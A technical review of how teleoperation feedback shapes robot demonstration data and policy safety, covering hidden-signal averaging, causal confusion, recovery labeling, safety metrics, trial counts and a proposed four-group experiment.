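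A filter that compares each path with a straight line can mistake a necessary swerve for a detour. Suppose a gripper has to travel 300 mm and swings 50 mm to the side at the halfway point to avoid a cup. If both halves of the path are straight, it measures 316 mm, or 5% more than the direct route. A 100 mm swing adds 20%, which isn't far below the 33% that the Maniformer team measured for its detours. The filter should therefore compare each path with the shortest one that clears the obstacle by the required margin. Developers should also check that the obstacle was real, because a faulty sensor can make the handle vibrate and cause the demonstrator to swerve when the task doesn't require it.

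Most recordings lack the information needed to apply the test. To judge why someone made a correction, a reviewer needs a log of the system's delay and any warnings. Hu and colleagues argue that each policy makes its own mistakes, so developers have to train an early version and see where it goes wrong to judge whether the policy would reach the state. No experiment has compared policies trained on data sorted this way, so the case for the test is still inferred from separate findings.

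### Labeling recoveries and scoring them separately

Developers can also keep imperfect episodes and label them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose robot model whose training data include failures and low-quality demonstrations. Each episode can have a speed label and a quality rating from 1 to 5, and human annotators mark segments that contain a mistake. When the robot runs, its prompt can specify high speed, quality 5 and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues report that detailed labels allowed the model to learn from mixed-quality data without hurting its performance.

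A low quality label for a whole episode also applies to any recovery in it, though. If an annotator gives an episode 2 out of 5 because the robot dropped a cup, the model learns to associate the regrasp with quality 2. A robot set to act at quality 5 might then be less likely to regrasp a cup when it needs to. Marking only the failed grasp as a mistake would avoid part of this problem, since the regrasp would not be labeled as a mistake.

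Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared labels against filtering and weighting on 5,000 flawed human demonstrations in simulation. One of their scoring rules gives credit for approaching the object until the gripper first touches it, and after that only for the object's progress toward its goal. A demonstrator who reaches back for a dropped object therefore earns nothing until the object moves toward the goal again.

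Labels based on this rule, with one rating for the whole episode, still raised average success for all three models tested, from 57.4% to 58.0%, from 5.1% to 8.8% and from 25.8% to 27.8%. The smallest increase could easily be due to chance, and filtering worked better than labels for one model. Yan and colleagues also found that one label per episode usually worked better than labels for short segments. This is some evidence against marking recoveries separately, but their segment labels measured progress over ten frames and didn't specifically identify mistakes or recoveries.

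Some newer datasets identify errors. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) labeled the frames in which a robot dropped an object or closed its gripper on nothing, in episodes that all ended in success. Their progress target rises during normal work, falls during an error and then rises again. Suppose progress has been rising by 0.001 per frame and has reached 0.50 when a 100-frame error begins. The target falls to 0.40 during the error. If the current stage ends at 0.75 and 250 frames remain, the target then rises by 0.0014 per frame, faster than before the error. A filter that rewarded rising progress would remove the error and keep the recovery.

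The same dataset shows that ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. In 1,953 demonstrations of parcel handling, annotators found 18 errors, covering 461 of about 584,000 labeled frames. A second task had 400 errors, partly because its data included runs in which a person corrected a policy.

But a progress label doesn't always identify what a policy should learn. *Grana* (2026) follows a robot that loses a screw with six of nine subtasks complete. For the next 19 seconds, the robot picks up a drill, brings it to the empty hole, puts it back and reaches toward the screw. *Grana* holds progress at 6/9 throughout, then raises it to 7/9 over the following 10 seconds as the robot picks up the screw and inserts it. The label gives no credit for the trip with the drill, which a policy shouldn't copy, or for reaching back toward the screw, which is part of the recovery. *Event2Reward* (2026)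 instead marks the loss of a completed step and its restoration as separate events, such as fruit falling from the gripper and the robot grasping it again. Software could use the interval between them to find possible recoveries for a person to check.

*EgoRecovery* (2026) goes further by handling recoveries separately during training. People stage failures and recover from them with their own hands while a head-mounted camera records. The model learns from these recordings what a correction should achieve, and a separate output, called a gate, determines when this learned goal should influence the robot's actions. Robots trained this way recovered better than those trained without the gate. This supports keeping recoveries apart from ordinary demonstrations, although Hu and colleagues' doubts about staged failures also apply.

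Feedback for demonstrators could make the same separation. After a drop, the screen could show one score for the ordinary part of the episode and another for the recovery, based on whether the demonstrator returned the gripper to a familiar position without pressing too hard or hitting anything. The advice could then be to grip more firmly next time but keep the recording. The recovery score should measure how well people recover rather than how often, because demonstrators competing on a leaderboard would soon learn to drop objects on purpose to earn points.

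## Can the policy perceive what the demonstrator was told?

Suppose an operator is pushing a plug into a socket by remote control. The plug catches on the rim, the force at the robot's wrist climbs to 25 N, and the operator's handle vibrates. The operator backs off, shifts the plug sideways and tries again. A policy ought to learn this correction, because the operator was responding to the task and the robot will sometimes jam a plug too. But a plug pressing on the rim with 5 N looks the same on camera as one pressing with 25 N. If the policy receives only images, its training data will contain nearly identical images after which the operator sometimes kept pushing and sometimes backed off.

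Feedback can do harm even if it removes no recoveries from the data, because the demonstrator acts on a signal that the policy never receives. The policy therefore cannot learn from the data when to make the demonstrator's corrections.

### Averaging over a missing signal

Let o be what the policy observes and z the signal that only the demonstrator receives. The demonstrator's action depends on both, so a = f(o, z). A policy that receives only o, and is trained to minimize squared error, learns the average action over the values of z that occurred with that observation:

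π(o) = Σ P(z | o) × f(o, z), summed over all values of z.

Suppose the handle vibrates in 20% of the frames that show the plug touching the rim. The operator pushes at 10 mm/s when the handle is still and retreats at 20 mm/s when it vibrates. The policy learns to push at the average velocity, 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 mm/s. This is slower than the operator pushes when the force is low, but the policy doesn't stop when the force is high. If the arm has a stiffness of 5,000 N per meter and the rim doesn't move, the force grows by 20 N every second.

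A policy that chooses among several possible actions instead of averaging them would retreat about 20% of the time, whatever the force. High force was also rare in the recordings because the operator always backed away from it, so a policy that doesn't back away will encounter it more often than the operator did.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result and gives an example in which imitation does worse than ignoring the teacher. A student faces four doors. One opens with a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2. A teacher who knows which door gives 2 opens it immediately. A student who copies the teacher picks one of those three doors at random and gets −2/3 on average, but could have gotten 1 by learning the code.

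Force feedback could create a similar problem. An operator can safely press close to the force limit if a vibration will warn them in time. A policy that copies this behavior but gets no warning takes a much larger risk.

More demonstrations don't solve this, because they only make the policy's estimate of the average more precise. The damage depends on how much o reveals about z. If the camera shows the plug bending under high force, the policy can learn when to retreat. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact criterion for deciding from a causal diagram of the task whether imitation is possible when expert and learner sense different things.

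Warnings about joint limits should do little harm, since the policy usually receives the joint positions. A warning that the robot's elbow is about to hit a shelf is riskier if no camera shows the shelf. The policy can learn the detour around it as part of its usual path, but it won't adapt if someone moves the shelf. Force warnings are the most likely to cause trouble, because images and joint positions may not show how hard the robot is pressing.

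### When an extra input misleads the policy

Giving the policy more information can also make it perform worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from images that include a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the recorded braking very well. It fails on the road because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. A policy trained with the dashboard hidden drives well.

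In the hidden-signal problem, the policy can't observe something that caused the demonstrator's action. Causal confusion is a different problem, in which the policy observes something that merely accompanies the action and relies on it as if it were the cause. As an example, de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game. Policies that also received the car's past path predicted recorded driving better than policies without it, but averaged 6.5 collisions rather than 3.4. Collision counts varied widely in both groups.

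A recorded warning could mislead a policy in the same way as the brake light. Suppose the handle also vibrates when the hand moves too fast. A quick retreat from an obstacle sets off the vibration, so the two often occur together in the recordings. A policy that receives the vibration signal could learn to retreat when the signal is on. When running alone, the robot would then wait for the signal before retreating, but only its own retreat could trigger the signal.

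de Haan and colleagues address the problem by training one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then find the right subset by querying an expert or by running the different versions and comparing their rewards. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), causal confusion remains a hazard. Researchers have so far needed a separate fix for each form of it or the expensive alternative of querying an expert while the policy runs.

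### An object that only the operator knew about

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* includes a direct test of missing information. A block lay outside the robot's initial camera view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down elsewhere. The Maniformer team collected demonstrations in three ways and ran the resulting policies 30 times each:

| How operators chose the hand | Policy chose the correct arm | Policy completed the task |
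|---|---|---|
| They stood in the room and could see the block | 50% | 33% |
| They saw only the robot's view but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| They leaned the robot over until its camera showed the block, then chose | 100% | 60% |

A random choice would be right half the time, so the policies in the first two rows had learned nothing about which hand to use. Limiting operators to the robot's view made almost no difference as long as they remembered where the block was. The policy could choose correctly only when the demonstrations included the search.

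The search probably improved little apart from the choice of arm. If the robot could succeed only with the correct arm, it completed 10 of the 15 attempts in which it used that arm in the first condition, 12 of 16 in the second and 18 of 30 in the third. These rates are similar, and the third is the lowest.

The experiment tested what operators knew and gave them no instrumented feedback. The averaging argument applies to both knowledge and feedback, because whether z comes from memory or from a vibrating handle makes no difference to the policy. The search may transfer less well to feedback. The block stayed in one place, so one look was enough for the rest of the episode. Contact force changes from moment to moment, and moving the camera may not reveal it.

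### What the operator felt and what the policy sensed

Several recent studies gave operators force feedback and then trained policies on the demonstrations. The results are easier to compare if we separate what the operator felt from what the policy could sense.

*PACE* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that policies need the feedback their demonstrators received. Operators felt the contact forces through a motorized handle while a robot inserted keys, plugs and connectors. They recorded about 160 demonstrations per task, including retreats after collisions, as in the plug example. All the policies trained on the same demonstrations, and each made 30 attempts at each of five tasks. A policy with only cameras and the robot's own position succeeded 10% of the time. The same kind of policy succeeded 46% of the time when it also received a fingertip touch signal,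 and *PACE*'s own design, which makes fuller use of touch, succeeded 91% of the time.

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *ViHaTeleop*, built a low-cost system in which small motors on the operator's fingers vibrate according to how far the robot's fingertip sensors are pressed in. Nine people tried six tasks, five times with vibration and five times without. Vibration raised success on every task, by 2 to 16 percentage points, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers then trained policies in simulation on about 50 demonstrations and ran each policy 100 times per task:

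| Task | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole | 10% | 27% |
| Stacking cubes | 27% | 36% |
| Placing fruit | 11% | 9% |

Only the peg result is unlikely to be due to chance. The table also doesn't show whether vibration improved the demonstrations, because Zhu and colleagues didn't compare policies trained with and without it.

A force signal can also help with recovery. In *Improving Low-Cost Teleoperation* (2025), a policy that received joint forces detected that it had missed a drawer handle from the lack of resistance as it pulled away, then went back and grasped the handle. The policy without force information couldn't recover. With force information, success with the drawers rose from 62% to 93%, but success on a nut-assembly task, where force mattered less, fell from 60% to 42%.

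Letting the operator feel force can still matter when the policy can sense it. *HapticWorld* kept the policy's inputs the same and switched only the operator's torque feedback on or off. With feedback, success rose from 14 to 19 of 20 real trials at opening a microwave and from 6 to 16 of 20 at tipping a box upright. Including the whiteboard task described earlier, the totals were 54 successes in 60 trials with feedback and 25 in 60 without.

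In the same experiments, image-only policies trained in an earlier simulator without torque succeeded in 19 of 60 trials. Chance could easily explain the difference between 19 and 25, so adding torque to the policy's inputs seems to have done little when operators hadn't felt it. If an operator can't feel the force, their actions don't depend on it, and the demonstrations contain no response to force for the policy to copy. *HapticWorld* did not test the remaining combination, in which the operator feels torque but the policy receives only images.

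Tan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *HAPCOMPASS*, measured how hard the trained robot pressed, which most studies of feedback have not done. Their device is a ring with a vibrating motor that turns to show the direction of the contact force. They used it to record ten demonstrations of pushing a fragile wooden key into a lock, then recorded ten more with an ordinary controller that vibrates without showing direction. They trained a policy on each set, giving both policies touch readings and the robot's position but no camera images.

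| Over 10 trials of the policy | Directional vibration | Ordinary vibration |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 60% |
| Average peak force | 24.6 N | 65.8 N |
| Average peak bending torque | 3.8 N·m | 5.3 N·m |

The difference in success could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.30), but the difference in force is large enough that variation between trials is unlikely to explain it. The policy trained with directional feedback moved the key in response to the forces it sensed, while the other policy did not. We should expect this if a policy learns to use a signal only from a demonstrator who used it.

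But the ordinary controller also tracked the operator's hand by a different method, so directional vibration was not the only difference between the conditions. Tan and colleagues trained one policy per condition and simplified the task by lining up the key in advance. Two expert operators doing the full task also pressed less hard with directional vibration, but the gap was much smaller, averaging 66 N against 80 N. The result still matters because the policy's contact force dropped a lot, even if the study can't establish the cause.

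Yan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-F*, did the opposite and let the operator feel a force that the policy could not sense. Their software measured the gap between the gripper's commanded and actual positions, and a motorized arm turned this gap into resistance. The policies received only two camera views and the robot's joint positions. In simulation, they trained policies on 50 demonstrations per condition and report higher success with feedback on every task: 95% against 60% at lifting a block, 53% against 30% at stacking blocks and 75% against 65% at wiping a table. They don't clearly state the number of trials. If it was about 20 per condition, only the lifting result is unlikely to be due to chance.

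| Study | What the operator felt | What the policy sensed | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Xu and colleagues | Force | Cameras and touch, or cameras alone | 46% or 10% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Vibration | Cameras and touch, or cameras alone | 24% or 16% |
| *HapticWorld* | Torque, or nothing | Camera and torque | 90% or 42% |
| Tan and colleagues | Directional or ordinary vibration | Touch and position | 90% or 60% |
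| Yan, Fu and colleagues | Force, or nothing | Cameras and joint positions | 74% or 52%, averaged over tasks |

None of these studies varied both the operator's feedback and the policy's inputs in a full comparison. Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, came close using a visual display. Eighteen novices controlled a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. The display showed the hand's real shape, 11 dots marking its fingertips and joints, or the same dots with only the thumb and index finger highlighted. The researchers then trained policies that observed either a dense 3D scan or the positions of the dots and two points on the mug.

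Demonstrations made with the highlighted thumb and index finger gave the worst novice policies with the 3D scan (46.3%) and the best with the dots (57.3%), so the same recordings can be relatively poor data for one policy and good data for another. But people who saw all the dots highlighted had the same points on screen, and their demonstrations gained at most 0.7 percentage points when the policy used the dots instead of the scan. Sharing a representation with the policy therefore can't fully explain the difference. The highlighted dots also brightened near the mug, a cue that neither policy received, and the two policies used different networks.

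### How a policy that can't feel force can still improve

The results from Yan, Fu and colleagues seem to contradict the hidden-signal argument, as does the door study by Cuan and colleagues, whose policy saw only images. But feedback can make visible motion more regular, and the policy can learn that part of the improvement. The variation in actions that the policy sees for one observation has two parts:

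total variance = average variance for a fixed z + variance between the average actions for different z.

In the plug example, the operator's switch between pushing at 10 mm/s and retreating at 20 mm/s adds 0.8 × 0.2 × 30² = 144 mm²/s² of variance that can't be predicted from the policy's inputs. If the operator's velocity varies around each of these values with a standard deviation of 5 mm/s, that adds 25 mm²/s², for a total of 169. Suppose that without vibration the operator guesses at the force and hesitates, so the velocity varies with a standard deviation of 15 mm/s, for a variance of 225 mm²/s². The demonstrations with feedback are then more consistent given the policy's inputs, even though those inputs don't show why the operator retreats.

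Yan, Fu and colleagues think more consistent actions may explain their lifting result. Operators took an average of 7.0 seconds (standard deviation 0.7) to lift the block with feedback and 8.9 seconds (standard deviation 1.3) without it. With feedback, they could feel the gripper touch the table and probably used that as a cue to close the gripper. The policy didn't need to feel the table, because it could learn the height at which the gripper closed. The gain was smallest for wiping, where an operator has to regulate force continuously. This fits the argument, but three tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

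A policy of this kind depends on conditions staying the same. Suppose feedback helps operators press an eraser to a depth that gives 10 N, and the policy learns that depth. If someone then mounts the board 3 mm closer, an arm with a stiffness of 5,000 N/m will press 15 N harder, and the policy will receive no signal that it should back off. A test with the board in its original place would show higher success but not reveal this danger.

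### Ways to close the gap

The easiest remedy starts with recording the signal. If the log shows when the handle vibrated, developers can find the moments when operators changed direction in response and check whether a model could have predicted the change from the images alone. They can then drop those moments from the training data or give the policy another input. If that input is the logged warning, the robot must be able to produce the same warning when it runs alone, and developers must watch for causal confusion. None of the haptic studies above tested a policy trained with the operator's actual warning as an input.

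Giving the policy the same sensor has the most experimental support. It requires a working sensor on every robot, including those that never collect data, and sensors need upkeep. The touch sensors that Tan and colleagues used could deform slightly after forceful contact, so the software had to reset their baseline whenever the gripper wasn't touching anything. The nut-assembly result suggests that extra inputs can also hurt performance when the task doesn't need them.

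Policies that plan several commands at a time need a way to react to sudden contact. Chen, Xu and colleagues used changes in touch to correct the next five commands, which cover a quarter of a second of movement. Success fell from 91% to 67% without this correction.

Robots without force sensors may be able to estimate force from the gap between the commanded and actual positions. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proposes giving this information to the policy. However, the policy then receives its own past commands and may learn just to repeat them. To discourage this, the researchers disturbed the robot and had operators recover from the disturbances, which they describe as an incomplete fix.

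Developers can instead limit the demonstrator to what the policy observes. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026), operators drove mobile robots either while watching the scene directly or through the robot's onboard camera. The camera view could lead operators to choose worse routes, but all the policies trained on camera-view demonstrations did substantially better than those trained on direct-view ones. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) found that hiding information from demonstrators, such as the shape of the hole in a peg-insertion task, made them explore more and produced policies that coped better with new tasks. Demonstrators did not explore if too little was hidden, and could act almost at random if too much was.

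This remedy suits visual information better than force feedback. Removing an operator's vibration feedback would match their information to that of an image-only policy, but they might press harder and damage something. In *HapticWorld*, removing torque feedback also made the trained policies much worse. The block experiment shows that matching the view isn't enough when the operator remembers something the camera hasn't captured.

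The last option is to include the search for the information in the demonstration, as the operators did when they leaned the robot over to look for the block. This adds time to every episode, and the policy needs memory of what it saw. Developers also have to stop filters from deleting the search as an unnecessary detour. For force, an operator could press lightly and watch whether the plug moves before pushing harder, but none of these studies tested that.

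*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) gives conditions under which a policy with memory can learn to act almost as well as a better-informed expert. The policy must be able to work out the missing information from what it observes over time and recover from mistakes it makes before then. It could recover from a gentle test push, but not from one that breaks the plug. Training also has to include corrections while the policy runs, because learning from recordings alone often fails.

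## How to measure whether feedback made a policy safer

Two policies can complete tasks equally often but break safety rules at different rates. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot policies on 200 simulated household tasks with safety rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it or not toppling a cup. Software checked the rules at every step. Two of the trained policies, π0 and π0.5, completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%), but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of its runs and π0.5 in 17.5%. Depending on the policy, 6% to 21% of successful runs included a violation.

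A low violation rate can also mislead, because a robot that touches nothing commits few violations. Before training on these tasks, three policies completed almost none of them but appeared safe in 78% to 83% of runs. In half to four-fifths of those safe runs, the robot never touched an object that mattered to the task. Peng and colleagues therefore also report the violation rate among runs in which the robot touched such an object. Training cut π0.5's rate in those runs from 54% to 21%. Its overall rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%, because the share of runs in which it touched such an object rose from 41% to 84%. A policy trained on timid demonstrations might likewise look safe in a collision count because it stops short of obstacles.

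*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh et al., 2026) divides the number of violations by the number of opportunities for one, such as each grasp or release. If one policy drops 5 objects in 100 grasps and another drops 2 in 20, the second drops fewer objects but drops them at twice the rate. Policies that succeeded more often had fewer violations per opportunity on simple tabletop tasks but not on a harder set of kitchen tasks, so success is a poor substitute for measuring safety.

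### A direct comparison in simulation

One experiment comes close to testing the whole chain from feedback to policy safety. For *OopsieVerse*, Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026) built software that gives each simulated object a health score of 100 and subtracts points for damage from force, heat or liquid. Operators controlled a simulated robot through five tasks, including shelving a cereal box among bottles and glasses, lifting an egg and pouring water near a laptop. They saw live health bars in half of the demonstrations and only the ordinary video in the other half. Each task had 30 or 45 demonstrations per condition. The policies received processed camera images and the robot's own state, but not the health scores.

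Each policy ran 30 times per task, and a completed run counted as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. Policies trained on demonstrations collected with health bars completed the tasks safely much more often than policies trained on demonstrations collected without them. Pooling all the demonstrations and deleting the damaging parts also helped. A policy trained on the unfiltered pool always finished the counter-wiping task, but safely only 35% of the time.

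This is the most direct evidence so far that feedback can make a policy safer. But Balaji and colleagues don't state how many operators took part or how they were assigned to conditions, so skill or practice could explain part of the difference. They also tested two tasks on a real robot. Policies trained without health bars behaved unsafely in 15 of 20 runs, and policies trained on filtered data did so in 3 of 20. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, but the filtered data came from both kinds of demonstration, so this test supports filtering more than live feedback.

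The health score also doesn't register near misses, so it can't be used to tell whether the feedback removed near-miss states from the data. In this simulator, a wineglass takes no damage from a load of 15 N but loses all 100 points in a single step at 16 N, so an operator who presses with 14 N keeps a perfect score.

### Measuring the demonstrations

Three measurements would. The simplest is the share of recorded frames that show a near-miss state.

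Counting only near-miss frames can mislead, though, because the count doesn't show how many times a demonstrator recovered. Suppose a camera records 20 frames a second. One demonstrator holds the peg 8 mm from the obstacle for ten seconds, while another comes within 4 mm ten times and steers away after one second each time. Both record 200 near-miss frames, but the second demonstrator provides ten examples of recovery. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) groups near-miss frames into events for a similar reason, merging those separated by short gaps.

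A completed recovery could begin when the margin falls below the near-miss threshold δ and end when it rises above 2δ, if no violation happens in between and the task then continues. The higher margin at the end keeps a hand trembling around the 10 mm line from being counted as dozens of recoveries. The log should include the smallest margin in each recovery, since steering away from 9 mm teaches little about steering away from 2 mm.

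The last measurement is Belkhale and colleagues' action variance, the spread of actions, calculated only for near-miss frames. If demonstrators steer away in half of those frames and keep drifting closer in the rest, a policy may learn nothing useful about near misses even though the dataset contains many.

These measurements might explain a result from Peng and colleagues, whose 8,000 training demonstrations all finished the task without breaking a rule. On tasks that involved putting objects in a cabinet, the rate of safe completion stayed near zero even when the number of demonstrations per task increased from 8 to 40. Peng and colleagues suggest that the policy may have needed demonstrations of near-failure states and recoveries, but they didn't test this, and the cabinet tasks may have been too hard.

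### Measuring the policy

In a survey of research up to April 2026, Kim and colleagues noted a shortage of safety benchmarks for robot manipulation. Several have appeared since, and they include usable definitions.

The number of violations per trial depends on what counts as a violation. *RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) counts a collision if an object other than the target moves more than 1 cm or turns more than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), or if the robot keeps pressing on furniture with more than 10 N. Brushing a cup without shifting it doesn't count. The paper reports the collision rate separately from the rate of success without a collision, so readers can tell harmless failures from dangerous ones.

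*Peak force* needs a limit suited to the object. *ReForce* (2026) uses 1 N for a paper cup and 3 N for a pair of tongs, and counts the trials that exceed the limit. A single bad sensor reading can determine the peak, so it helps to also report the share of frames above the limit, as *Force-Modulated Dexterity* (2026) does.

*Smallest margin*, the closest a policy comes to an obstacle, reveals danger that a collision count misses. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained simulated robot arms to reach past two pillars that the policies couldn't observe. One group of policies was penalized only for hitting a pillar and had a smallest margin of 9.6 mm. A second group was also penalized for coming within 80 mm of a pillar and had a smallest margin of 47.9 mm. When Hao widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm, the first group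 reached the goal without a collision less than 10% of the time, and the second more than 88% of the time. The larger margin made the second group's paths about 19% longer.

Hao's policies learned from rewards instead of demonstrations, but the same test would suit the peg task, where the policy can't observe the obstacle either. An experimenter could move the obstacle 10 mm closer to the usual path and count the collisions.

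*Recovery rate* is the share of tasks a policy completes when it starts from a situation that has already gone wrong. For *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took simulated runs that had gone wrong, replayed the commands up to the point where they did, and then let the policy under test take over. One policy completed 98.83% of tasks from normal starts but only 48.00% from a set of 200 disrupted situations. Another completed fewer tasks from normal starts (94.17%) but more from the same disrupted situations (64.40%).

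The source of these situations affects how well a policy appears to recover. In one of the two simulators, policies recovered from only 15% to 20% of the situations taken from their own failed runs, while the best other policy recovered from 58% to 70% of the same situations. Taking starting points only from the failures of policies trained without feedback would therefore make those policies look unfairly bad. The starting points should come equally from every group, or from a disturbance chosen in advance, such as the one in *RePO-VLA* (2026), which holds the gripper open for about a second just as it begins to grasp. The experimenter should also count violations during each recovery, because *RoboRecover*'s rate only measures whether the robot finishes the task.

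### How many trials, and how many people?

The ARCap policy trained by Chen and colleagues had no collisions in 20 trials. If a policy collides with probability p, the chance of 20 clean trials is (1 − p)^20. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 13.9%.

At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with a robot that hits something in one run out of seven. It takes 59 runs without a collision to bring this upper limit on the collision rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

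Comparing the safety of two policies takes many trials. Distinguishing a 5% collision rate from a 10% rate with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 435 independent trials per group. The same formula gives the 356 trials that *Physical AI* (2026) recommends for distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a careful protocol from the Toyota Research Institute with 50 blind trials per task and policy on real hardware. With 50 trials per group, an experiment would detect the difference between 5% and 10% only about 15% of the time. Tests that let the experimenter stop early can reduce the number of trials. The one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) needed up to 32% fewer than earlier methods.

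These calculations treat every trial as independent, but trials of one policy share whatever that policy learned badly. With k trials per policy, the required number of trials grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between policies. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Around a collision rate of 7.5%, that means the policies' true rates differ with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

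| Trials per policy | Policies needed per group | Total trials per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 435 | 435 |
| 10 | 83 | 830 |
| 30 | 57 | 1,710 |
| 100 | 48 | 4,800 |

Each group would need 44 policies even with unlimited trials. *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) accordingly treats each independently trained policy as one observation, although it tests each one in 128 environments.

In research on feedback, the unit of analysis has to be the demonstrator. Five policies trained on one person's recordings all reflect that person's habits, so averaging their results reduces the random variation from training but still gives only one observation. The 36 participants in Bilal and colleagues' study are far too few to detect a difference of this size in collision rates.

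Measuring the smallest margin or peak force takes fewer demonstrators than counting collisions, because every trial gives a measurement even if nothing goes wrong. If feedback has a large effect, shifting a policy's average margin by 0.8 standard deviations, about 25 demonstrators per group are enough. A small experiment would therefore use the margin as its main outcome and also report collisions.

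### An experiment to separate the four views

Suppose 100 people learn to carry a peg past an obstacle by remote control, and the experimenter assigns 25 at random to each of four groups. Everyone has a screen that draws the peg's path, and color can show its distance from the obstacle. Only the timing of the color differs:

- *No feedback:* the path stays gray.
- *Concurrent feedback:* the path is colored as the peg moves.
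- *Delayed feedback:* the path is gray during the run and colored afterward.
- *Faded feedback:* live color appears on every early practice run, then on fewer, and never during recording.

The signal and the screen stay the same across conditions, which avoids the problem in Takahashi and colleagues' experiment, where the vibration and the colored path differed in more than timing. Everyone gets the same amount of practice and the same pause after each run.

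After practice, each person records for an hour in their assigned condition. A week later, everyone records for another hour with a gray path. The group that never had feedback shows how much people change through practice alone. The policies must receive the obstacle's position or a camera view that shows it. Otherwise, they could do poorly just because they lacked information the demonstrators had.

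The experimenter trains some policies on 30 randomly chosen demonstrations from each person, and others on everything each person recorded in the hour. Comparing the groups on the first set of policies tests whether feedback makes each demonstration more useful. Comparing them on the second tests whether feedback makes an hour of work more useful, even if it slows people from 60 demonstrations an hour to 40. Each dataset needs several training runs, say five, and the people who test the policies shouldn't know which group's demonstrations each policy was trained on.

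To test how much recoveries matter, the experimenter copies every dataset and replaces a fifth of the demonstrations in each copy with deliberate recoveries, so that each demonstrator's two datasets can be compared. One experienced operator can record the recoveries for every demonstrator. Hu and colleagues argue that each policy makes its own mistakes, so the recoveries should start from states where pilot policies from all four groups went wrong. The experimenter also runs further copies of every dataset through the same filter for poor demonstrations.

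| View | What the demonstrations should show | What the policies should show |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations make policies safer | Larger margins and more consistent actions with feedback | Fewer violations with feedback; added recoveries change little |
| Removing errors removes recovery | Fewer near misses and completed recoveries with feedback | Feedback lowers recovery from displaced starts; added recoveries close the gap |
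| Lasting skill matters most | After a week, the concurrent group does worse than the delayed and faded groups | Policies trained on the second session follow the same order |
| Fix the equipment or the data | Groups differ before filtering | Groups are about equally safe after filtering |

The clearest test of the second view is whether adding recovery demonstrations helps the feedback groups more. Suppose policies recover from 50% of displaced starts when their demonstrators had no feedback and 40% when they did. Adding recovery demonstrations raises both figures to 65%. The gain is 25 points with feedback and 15 without, and the 10-point difference suggests that feedback had removed useful examples. If both groups gained 15 points instead, feedback would have lowered the recovery rate in some other way. If feedback reduced near misses in the data but left the recovery rate unchanged, the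 concern about coverage would be unfounded for this task.

More than one view could be right. For example, live feedback might give the largest margins from normal starts but the lowest recovery rate from displaced ones. In that case, developers should keep the feedback and add demonstrations of recovery.

If 100 people each complete two sessions, and the experimenter trains five policies per session with added recoveries and five without, that already makes 2,000 policies. Testing each one 20 times takes 40,000 trials, which is feasible in simulation, since Peng and colleagues ran more than 23,000. On a real robot, the experimenter could test one policy per person ten times, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes a trial. This would measure margins reasonably well but would still miss modest differences in collision rates.

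### Collecting near misses without breaking things

An experiment like this needs people and policies to bring the robot close to collisions, and some collisions will happen. Nobody should be within the robot's reach during these recordings. A foam obstacle of the same shape and color can replace a hard one, and the software can stop the robot when force exceeds a limit.

Simulation removes the physical risk. Operators can break virtual wineglasses until they have recorded good recoveries, and software can measure every margin exactly. But simulation is less reliable for estimating how often a real robot will do harm. Peng and colleagues ran policies under 12 matched conditions, with 30 runs per condition in simulation and 30 on a real arm. Success rates in the two settings were strongly correlated (r = 0.91), but violation rates were not (r = 0.09). Part of this mismatch may be because the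 scenes matched only approximately, and because a person judged the real violations while software judged the simulated ones.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate real performance. The more closely the simulated and real results agree, the fewer real trials this approach needs, so it should help much more with success rates than with violations.

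Low speed makes real collisions milder. At 0.05 m/s instead of 0.25 m/s, a moving arm has one twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy and covers a fifth of the distance before anyone can react. But speed makes little difference once the robot is pressing steadily, so contact tasks also need a compliant controller. Slow recordings miss the swinging and slipping of objects that happen at normal speed. Moving slowly also gives demonstrators more time to notice an error, which could hide the advantage of live feedback over delayed feedback.

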